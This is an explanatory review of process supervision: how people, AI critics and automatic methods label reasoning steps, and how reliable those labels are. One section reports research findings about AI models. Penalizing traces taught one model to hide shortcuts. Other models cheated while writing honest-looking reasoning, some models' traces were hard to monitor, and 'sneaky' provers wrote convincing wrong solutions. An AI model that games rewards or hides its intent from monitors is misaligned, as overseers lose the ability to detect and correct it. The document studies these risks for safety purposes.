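Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people who read a trace correctly understand how each line led to the next. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 GSM8K problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If its meaning changed, they concluded that the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

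Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about these traces. For each question, they had to pick which of four marked sentences, if removed, would change a particular later sentence. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and people with a scientific or technical background did no better than others. Scores were 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing.

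As with step labels, agreement among participants was poor evidence of accuracy. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was the right one only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

One question used the runner problem. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one of the four choices repeated the 60 meters from the problem. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model would have begun a sentence about what to find first.

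This example also shows why the test is hard. Deleting the sentence with the 60 meters made no difference because the model could still read the number in the problem. The remark about going step by step counted as a cause because it affected what the model wrote next, even if the final answer would have been the same without it.

A labeler can judge whether 3 × 60 is 180 without knowing any of this, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well people judge steps. But it suggests that someone who approves every step of a trace may still not know how the model reached its answer.

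### Mistakes that the model takes back

Current models write long traces in which they try ideas, make mistakes and correct themselves. Suppose that the model in the earlier fraction problem, after wrongly concluding that the numerator is 7, had continued like this:

6. Check: 7/(3 × 7 − 7) = 7/14 = 1/2, but the fraction should be 2/5.
7. The bracket in step 3 should expand to 6x − 14.
8. So 5x = 6x − 14, and the numerator is 14.

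The final answer is now right, but step 3 is still false. A labeler following DeepMind's rule would mark even the correction as incorrect, and a PRM800K labeler would never reach the check in step 6, the most useful line in the solution.

Whether step 3 is an error depends on what the text is for. In a solution meant for a student, a false line is a defect even if the model later corrects it. In private working, step 3 took up a few lines and led to the right answer. Penalizing every false line would also penalize almost every long trace, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over hundreds of steps.

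A more forgiving rule would penalize only mistakes that the model never corrects, but labelers would have to identify them. The labelers in Jia and Mu's study had written definitions with worked examples, and they disagreed only 12 times about whether the model had corrected an error or ignored it. The AI judge was much less consistent, classing between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations that reached the right answer as ignoring the error, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions.

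That study used fairly short solutions with one planted error each. In a long trace, a model may take back one of several related claims, or reject a result and then use it again. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that nobody can reliably reconstruct from such traces why a model did what it did. A sentence that looks like the model's reason for an action often fits several incompatible explanations. Schoen also describes a private shorthand that became more common as training went on, in which words such as "vantage" and "marinade" have unusual senses. A labeler can't judge whether a step is right without knowing what its words mean.

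### The advice against training on traces

In 2023, OpenAI expected process supervision to make reasoning easier to interpret because it "encourages the model to follow a human-approved process". Its experiments didn't test this, because OpenAI never used the labels to train the model that wrote the solutions.

OpenAI researchers later advised against training directly on a model's trace. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on their research, reading the trace can reveal cheating on programming tasks far more accurately than looking only at the model's actions, but training directly on it can quickly teach the model to hide its intent and keep cheating.

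Other researchers share the concern. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the ability to monitor traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, had also worked on DeepMind's 2022 study of process supervision. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report that monitoring traces has effectively detected misbehavior, but warn that it may stop working under different training methods or as models grow.

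The hope and the advice conflict because process supervision treats the trace as work to be improved, while someone looking for misbehavior treats it as evidence. Rewarding a model for a clean trace makes that evidence less reliable, because the model can earn the reward by dropping either the bad behavior or any mention of it. This is a minor concern when a model makes an honest attempt at an algebra problem, but it is much more serious when cheating would earn a high score.

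Google has seen this happen in its own training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without properly doing the task. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

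*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on the trace, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

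If shortcuts increased in line with those signs, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its traces would have seen a large improvement while its behavior got worse.

Traces can mislead even when developers don't penalize bad reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original outputs. The model learned to cheat while writing traces that described an honest attempt at the problem.

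Changes in how models work may also make traces less useful. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) describes concern that Astra might reason in ways people can't read. Recurrent depth means running some of a model's internal computation repeatedly, which lets it do more before it produces any text. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. But in the company's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models.

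### Judging the finished text instead

Developers can avoid part of this problem by having people judge the steps of a finished proof or report, without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning trace that came before it. Current reasoning models make this possible because they usually write the trace first and then a separate answer. In the early experiments at DeepMind and OpenAI, the reasoning and the solution were the same text.

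This works well for proofs. Whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from the previous line doesn't depend on how the model thought of it, and a valid proof is valid even if the model guessed it. False starts are also easier to deal with, because they don't belong in a finished proof. Uesato and colleagues note that steps can matter in themselves in education, where a student needs a correct explanation as well as a correct answer. For that purpose, the model doesn't need to have used the same explanation to find the answer.

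But labeling finished text can't achieve everything that advocates wanted from process supervision. A model could reason in ways people would reject and still write an excellent report that they approve. Training on the report might also affect the trace, since the same network writes both. If a model learns to leave doubts out of its reports, it may start leaving them out of its trace too.

When a report is based on evidence, its reader may also need to know how the AI system found that evidence. In the earlier example of two shop layouts, the system left 19 comparisons out of its report. Those comparisons would appear in its working, or in an automatic log of the programs it ran.

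The model doesn't write the log, so training the model to produce approved text doesn't directly change what the log records. If the system ran a separate program for each of the 20 comparisons, the labeler could count them all. But if it read the sales table, picked the most promising comparison inside the network and ran a program only for that one, the log would list only that comparison.

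## Can people be helped to judge steps better?

A reference solution makes steps easier to judge, but somebody must already have solved the problem. For new problems, researchers have tried using a second model to point out possible errors, training the first model to write solutions that are easier to check, and changing how the steps appear on screen. Each has improved people's judgments in experiments, though on much easier tasks than those where labelers will most need help.

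### A model that points out errors

Confirming an error that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques, short comments that each describe a flaw. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, and took about as long either way.

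OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, describe the bugs and rank critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Experienced programmers then reviewed code, either from scratch or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Those who started from the comments wrote more complete reviews.

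Neither experiment asked people to label reasoning steps. A bug in a program is similar to a wrong step. But a summary can be flawed just because it leaves something out, and most of the critiques in the 2022 study were about omissions.

### Missed errors, false alarms and undue trust

Even with critiques, labelers in the 2022 study missed the planted flaw 55% of the time. Critics can also miss faulty reasoning. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compared AI-written reviews of different versions of papers, some edited to damage the reasoning and others changed harmlessly. The AI systems failed to detect the damage, so a person relying on their reviews would get no warning of it.

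False alarms are harder to assess. In the 2022 study, the people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unassisted labelers' critiques valid, and 71% of the assisted labelers'. But assisted labelers wrote more critiques. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In the code reviews, people working alone reported the fewest nonexistent bugs, people using CriticGPT reported more, and CriticGPT alone reported the most. McAleese and colleagues could make the critic more cautious, but then it missed more real bugs.

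CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique on screen. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second labelers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The first group saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference doesn't measure how much the critiques helped people judge.

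*RealCritic* (2025) describes critiques that correctly call a solution wrong but blame the wrong step, a mistake that matters especially for step labels. Suppose a critic says that the mistake in the earlier fraction problem is the cross-multiplication in step 2, when it is the expansion in step 3. A labeler who knows from the answer key that the solution is wrong may be inclined to accept the critique. The verdict on the whole solution would be right, but the reward model would learn that a correct step was wrong.

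People may also trust a critique too much. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small peer review trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have pulled the ratings together, a risk the 2026 paper calls anchoring, but a trial with one paper and four raters can't establish this.

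The code reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, and their reviews were no more complete than those CriticGPT wrote alone. They helped mainly by removing bad comments.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Instead of helping the labeler read a difficult solution, developers can train the model to write a clearer one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are right. Training proceeds in rounds:

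1. The verifier trains on solutions whose final answers the researchers have checked, learning to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that the next verifier learns to reject the old tricks.
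4. Both models start again from their original state, and the next round begins.

The most successful version of the prover's reward is

R = c × r × V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise.

Here V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The value of c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, while r is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A correct solution therefore earns −1 if it is less convincing than average, even when the prover is in the helpful role. OpenAI similarly instructed PRM800K labelers to reject true steps that were hard to verify.

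OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples of sneaky solutions to a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the prover correctly made Shawna 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is correct, so to find the error a reader has to go back to the problem and see that Shawna is three times Aliya's age, not five times.

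### Did the training help people?

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They collected 15,983 judgments. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so the test is more informative about false alarms than one in which nearly every solution is wrong.

When OpenAI trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging the original model's. Over the rounds of the prover-verifier game, people judged solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The prover had also become much better at mathematics by then.

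But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained purely on answers. Kim and Lee (2026) report final accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people became less accurate as the training rounds progressed. They saw the solutions in training order over about a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. If the decline was real, the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which could be useful for testing labelers but dangerous elsewhere.

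The method worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused these problems. But if a verifier must be neither too weak nor too similar to the prover, it's unclear what happens as provers improve and the people reading their solutions don't.

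The experiment also tested how well people judged whole solutions, not whether they could find the wrong step. Training required an answer key, so developers who wanted to use the method for forecasts or research plans would have to hope that a model that learned to write clearly on solved problems would also write clearly on these tasks.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by training one model, the solver, to get right answers, and then a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for the prover in their own version of the ordinary game. They suggest that this prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.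 They used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge. As with any finished text, a sound translation needn't show how the solver found its answer.

Without such training, better models don't necessarily write clearer reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 84,000 traces from 12 models by giving weaker models part of a trace and checking whether they could finish the task. Traces from the best-performing models were among the least helpful to the weaker models. A trace that doesn't help a weak model might still be clear to a person, but the result gives little reason to expect clarity to improve by itself.

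### Changing what the labeler sees

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, changed the layout of the reasoning but not its content. They gave each of 125 university students ten solutions to grade-school problems. Each student saw all ten in one of four formats and had to decide whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

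One format was ordinary text. Another showed the text one step at a time, with each quantity in the same color wherever it appeared. A third looked like a short computer program, and the last was a diagram with lines connecting each result to the numbers it came from. The three interactive formats also kept the problem and a short summary of it next to the solution.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
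|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The verdicts are less impressive than they look, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group. With so few correct solutions, the experiment also provides very little evidence about how often students call a correct solution wrong. Locating the wrong step is a better test, because a student can't do it by always giving the same answer. The improvement in locating it, from 66.1% to 85.2%, is the strongest evidence here that a layout can help people judge steps.

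Zhou and colleagues also appear to have made a mistake in their statistics. They report exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, error locations and times, but three different measures would almost never give identical values. Their separate comparisons with ordinary text differ from one another and support the improvement in verdicts and locations, but not in speed.

A diagram probably helps most with errors like the one in the ages problem, where a reader could see that the line into Shawna's age started from the "five times" that belongs to her father. It should help less with a missing case, which has no box or line to inspect. Showing one step at a time could make some errors harder to find, as in Ought's film-review experiment, where labelers couldn't see the rest of the argument. Zhou and colleagues included nine types of error, but found no significant difference between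 formats for any single type.

An AI model also prepared the layouts in this experiment, working from solutions in which the wrong step was already marked. In ordinary use, nobody would know in advance where the error was. A model preparing the layout might misread a step or correct a mistake without flagging it, and the labeler would then judge a different solution from the original.

### A second reader

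Another way to change the task is to have several people judge the same solution and ask an expert to settle disagreements. This can't catch errors that everyone misses. Suppose two labelers each independently notice 40% of flawed solutions, as in the earlier rough estimate from DeepMind's data. They would disagree about 48% of the flawed solutions and both miss 36%. Even an expert who always decides correctly would raise the share caught only to 64%, because the expert wouldn't see the solutions that both labelers had passed.

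The second reader can also be a model. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 840 olympiad-style proofs by 14 AI models. The grader received a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. The correlation between each model's average score from the grader and its average from human experts was 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones, where 1 would be perfect.

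A grader's average can match an expert's even when their grades for individual proofs differ. If the grader gives one proof 7 points and another 0, while an expert does the reverse, both average 3.5. In a separate test, AI models sorted single proofs into four categories of quality without a reference solution or marking scheme. The best model chose the same category as the human grading 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

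Luong and colleagues write that their grader "shows potential in identifying nuances" that people might overlook, but they give no count or example. Their detailed examples are of the grader's failures. In one, a proof concluded that B is at least as large as C because A is at least as large as each of them, which doesn't follow (for example, A = 10, B = 3 and C = 8). The grader accepted the step, while the human expert gave the proof 0 out of 7. In another, a proof took an unexpected approach and omitted a condition that was easy to supply. The expert gave it 6, but the grader gave it 0.

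Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader in addition to human checking, not as a replacement. This makes sense if the two make different mistakes, because people can then look again wherever they disagree. It would work best if the expert graded the proof before seeing the automatic grade, since otherwise the expert might just agree with it.

### Judging the step or judging the helper

A labeler who gets help is still judging the step only if they can check what the helper says. If a critic points out that the expansion of 2(3x − 7) should contain 14, not 7, the labeler can multiply 2 by 7 and doesn't need to trust the critic. But if a critic says that the coefficients in the earlier graph-counting problem repeat in a cycle of twelve, not six, a labeler who doesn't know the theory can only judge whether the critic sounds convincing or has usually been right before.

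Silence is even harder to check, because when a critic raises no objection, the labeler has nothing to verify and may take the silence as approval. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognize flawed answers without being able to explain the flaws, so a lack of criticism didn't always mean that the model had detected no problem.

An overall rise in accuracy can hide this dependence. For example, a labeler might catch 60% of wrong steps alone, and a critic might catch 80%. If they make their mistakes independently and the labeler still reads every step, together they can catch up to 92%. If the labeler only checks the critic's objections, the labeler can catch at most 80%. An experiment that compared people with and without help would still show an improvement over 60%.

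Researchers could test whether labelers are judging the steps or the critic by using solutions with known errors, such as those that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues collected in *FindTheFlaws*. They could remove the critic's comments on some real errors and add plausible but false comments on sound steps. A labeler who judges the steps should still find many of the errors that have no comment and reject most of the false comments, while one who judges the critic will do neither.

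The danger grows if developers train a model on labels made with a critic's help. When many labelers use the same critic, their mistakes are no longer independent, and voting can't remove the ones they share. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may reduce some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. In part of the 2022 study, the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, so its critiques could miss errors in the summaries that it couldn't detect. Training on labels made with such a critic would reward solutions whose flaws neither the critic nor the labelers could detect.

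## Can step labels be produced without people?

The most common substitute for a human labeler is a model that tries to finish the solution from a given step. If the model can reach the right answer, the step was probably sound, and if it never can, something has probably gone wrong. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to label about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition math problems. People judged only 160 steps, as a check.

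### Finishing the solution many times

To label a step, a model writes N different completions that all start after that step. A program then compares their final answers with the answer key. There are two ways to turn the result into a label:

soft label = (completions with the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion has the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

Step 3 of the earlier fraction solution wrongly turns 5x = 2(3x − 7) into 5x = 6x − 7. Suppose a model continues from there eight times. Five completions conclude that the numerator is 7. In the other three, the model checks its result, finds that 7/14 isn't 2/5, and goes back and gets 14. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is 1, which marks the wrong step as correct.

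Sound steps can get bad labels too. If the model reaches the right answer from a sound step only 10% of the time, all eight completions will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the step will be labeled wrong. Writing more completions makes this error less likely but makes it more likely that a wrong step will be labeled sound. A model that recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time will do so at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared hard labels with people's verdicts on the 160 grade-school steps. The labels matched 86% of the time with four completions, but less often with more. If the model is equally likely to reach the right answer from a sound step and a wrong one, no number of completions can distinguish them.

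Completions also take a lot of computing time. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced this time by searching for the first error instead of testing every step. Their method, OmegaPRM, starts in the middle of a solution with a wrong final answer. If any completion from the midpoint succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. It keeps halving the remaining stretch until one step is left. With eight completions per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 completions instead of 128. By also reusing completions from earlier searches, they got 75 times as many labels from the same amount of computation.

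The search assumes that completions always show correctly whether the steps before them contain an error. In the fraction solution, it might test step 3 first. If even one completion repaired the error and reached the right answer, the search would then look for the error in steps 4 and 5, which follow correctly from step 3.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that "human supervision is still necessary", because somebody has to supply the questions and the right answers, although their abstract describes the process as free of human supervision. They note that the method would need changes to work on open-ended tasks, which, like the traffic forecast, have no answer key.

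### How much of the labeling is wrong?

The 86% figure comes from easy problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used seven models to produce hard labels for steps from PRM800K, whose problems are harder. The models' labels matched the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Guessing would give about 50% if sound and wrong steps were equally common, as the published figures suggest they roughly were.

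Some of these mismatches must be human mistakes. If PRM800K's labels are about 80% accurate, as the estimate Zeng and colleagues cite suggests, and errors in the two kinds of label are independent, the sampled labels were wrong on about 22% to 32% of steps, fewer than the mismatches suggest. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched people's 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion.

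Reward models learn these mistakes. In one example, a solution factors 10,101 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on sampled labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100.

Xie and colleagues reduced the noise in two stages. First, they used another language model to check whether each successful completion had explicitly reversed the step under test. If so, the completion no longer counted as a success for that step. In the fraction example, all three successful completions would be excluded, and step 3 would get the label 0. This raised the match with human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%. They then trained a PRM on the corrected labels, and wherever its score differed strongly from a label, they replaced the label with the score and trained again.

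The PRM's score on PROCESSBENCH, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and to 57.4 after the second. The PRM also gave the claim about 481 a score of only 35.8. The result is impressive for a method that used no human step labels in training, but the method relies on a second model's assessment and the PRM's own confidence. If both rate a faulty step as correct, neither stage will correct its label.

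### Sampled, model and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the sources of labels more directly. They labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once using sampled completions and once using a language model to judge each step. They then trained PRMs on both sets, as well as on Math-Shepherd's public data and PRM800K.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding first errors (PROCESSBENCH score) | Right answers when picking one of eight solutions |
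|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Sampled completions (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, although there were fewer of these labels and they covered only one set of problems. It compared better with the others as the problems got harder. On grade-school problems, it scored lower than the PRM trained on Qwen's sampled labels (68.2 against 74.0), but on the hardest problems it scored higher (44.3 against 19.8).

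The ranking of PRMs trained on Qwen's solutions and on PRM800K reverses when they are used to pick answers, though the differences are small. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a sampled label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so a PRM trained on such labels learns to predict answers and tolerates bad reasoning that leads to a right one. In PROCESSBENCH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the wrong step 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

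The chance of success can still be useful. Shen and colleagues measured it to find where programming agents went wrong. But people judged something different for PRM800K, where a step could be wrong even if a capable model would recover from it.

The best results came from combining the two automatic methods. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the sampled completions and the model judge placed its first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final PRM, trained on a larger collection filtered the same way, scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for a PRM of the same size trained on PRM800K.

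Automatic labels can train a better error-finder than a large set of human labels, at least when the automatic labels outnumber the human ones several times over. People still set the standard for that comparison, because expert labelers with reference solutions produced the correct verdicts in PROCESSBENCH. For problems nobody has solved, a model judge is a more promising substitute for human labelers than sampled completions, because it doesn't need an answer key.

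### How good are model judges?

The proofs in *Hard2Verify*, which experts labeled with the official solutions at hand, are a much harder test for model judges. The benchmark scores a judge by combining the share of correct steps it accepts, a, with the share of wrong steps it catches, c:

score = 2ac / (a + c).

A judge can't score well by accepting everything, because c would then be zero. The table gives the scores of some of the 29 models in the study.

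| Judge | Every step | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The Qwen model, the larger version of Zhang and colleagues' final PRM, had scored 78.3 on PROCESSBENCH. Its fall to 37.3 shows that a PRM's success on ordinary competition problems is weak evidence of its reliability on difficult proofs.

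Weak judges fail mainly by accepting nearly every step. Llama's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 accepted about 94% and caught about 79%. One open model approved a proof that divided the problem into cases and left one out, an error the expert labelers caught. The earlier proof about multiples of 3 had the same kind of gap.

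Small changes in how researchers use a model as a judge can affect its score a lot. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when researchers asked it for a verdict on every step and took the first rejection, instead of asking directly for the first error. Letting a model reason for longer also helped. But taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from one small model barely improved on a single judgment. The researchers suggest that a proof has to be checked sequentially, and that repeated hurried readings can't replace this. Voting would also help little if the judgments shared the same blind spots.

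Those judges date from 2025. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) tested newer ones on olympiad proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7. The judges saw a reference solution and graded each proof as a whole, so the results don't show how well they locate errors. A grade of at least 6 counted as a pass. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail verdict 85.5% of the time (kappa 0.68) at a total cost of $32.45, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 87.5% of the time (kappa 0.72) at a total cost of $0.32. Failing every proof would have given 71.5% agreement.

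Grayzel also required three cheap judges to agree before a proof could pass. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, this rule's verdict differed from the human grader's on 121. It passed 45 proofs that the human had failed and failed 76 that the human had passed.

To learn who was right, Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human in 22 cases, or 55%, and with the cheap judges in 18. Forty cases are too few to distinguish 55% from an even split. Wrongly passed proofs were also overrepresented in the sample, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the human more often on those. Weighting the results to match the mix among all 121 disputes lowers its agreement with the human to about 52%.

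Some disputes came from the scoring scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round the grade of a mostly correct proof with a gap up or down. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. Other disputes depended on conventions, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

GPT-5.5 is also a model and may share the cheap judges' mistakes, so its verdicts don't settle who was right. But if it was right every time, about half of the 121 disagreements were the human graders' errors, and even a perfect judge would agree with the graders on at most about 94% of the proofs. As judges become nearly as accurate as the human graders, agreement with those graders stops being a useful measure of progress. Researchers would then need proofs whose errors they know from some source other than human grading.

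### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

Developers can also avoid the problem by not labeling steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later updated to cover R1, DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, using only rewards that a program could compute. The program compared answers with a key, ran code, and checked that the model had put its reasoning in the required format.

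*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sets out DeepSeek's recorded reasons for abandoning PRMs, which it had tried early in the project. Small steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to make that judgment "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the system in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers would also have to keep retraining the reward model, which complicates the process.

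The first two reasons contradict two of the premises behind process supervision: that a task divides into meaningful steps and that someone can judge them without seeing the result. The third concerns whether the reward model can extend those judgments. DeepSeek gave these as practical reasons from one project, not as proof that PRMs can't work, but they became influential because R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

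An answer key was enough to train R1-Zero to reason well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek brought back human judgment to make R1's reasoning more readable. It began R1's training with thousands of examples of reasoning in a more human, conversational style. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance, and later used reward models trained on preferences to make the model more helpful and harmless.

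### Can outcomes reveal the value of each step?

DeepSeek's experience fits a theoretical result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes doesn't require much more data than learning from step rewards.

In their model, every step earns a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. If enough solutions share steps, a learner can work out each step's reward from the totals. Suppose one solution uses steps X and Y and earns 2 points, another uses X and Z and earns 1, and a third uses Y and Z and earns 1. Then X and Y must be worth 1 point each and Z must be worth 0, although nobody scored any of them separately.

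The theorem limits the error when a learner fits step rewards to totals and uses them to predict how well a new way of solving problems will do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the data, and |R| is the number of possible reward functions the learner considers. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new method takes any given step in any given situation than the method that produced the data. If the new method relies on steps that rarely appear in the data, C is huge and the guarantee is useless.

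The dependence on length is polynomial, which theorists consider mild, but the formula still requires 1,000 times as much data to keep the same guarantee for solutions ten times as long. In practice, a learner might need far less, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

Coverage is a demanding condition for language models. The theorem's main achievement is that the data need to cover only single steps in particular situations, not whole solutions. This helps when different solutions pass through the same situations, as when different chess games reach the same position. But a language model's situation is usually everything it has written so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line never share a later situation, and covering the last step means covering the whole solution. The theorem then helps only if the learner can recognize that two differently worded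 solutions have reached the same point.

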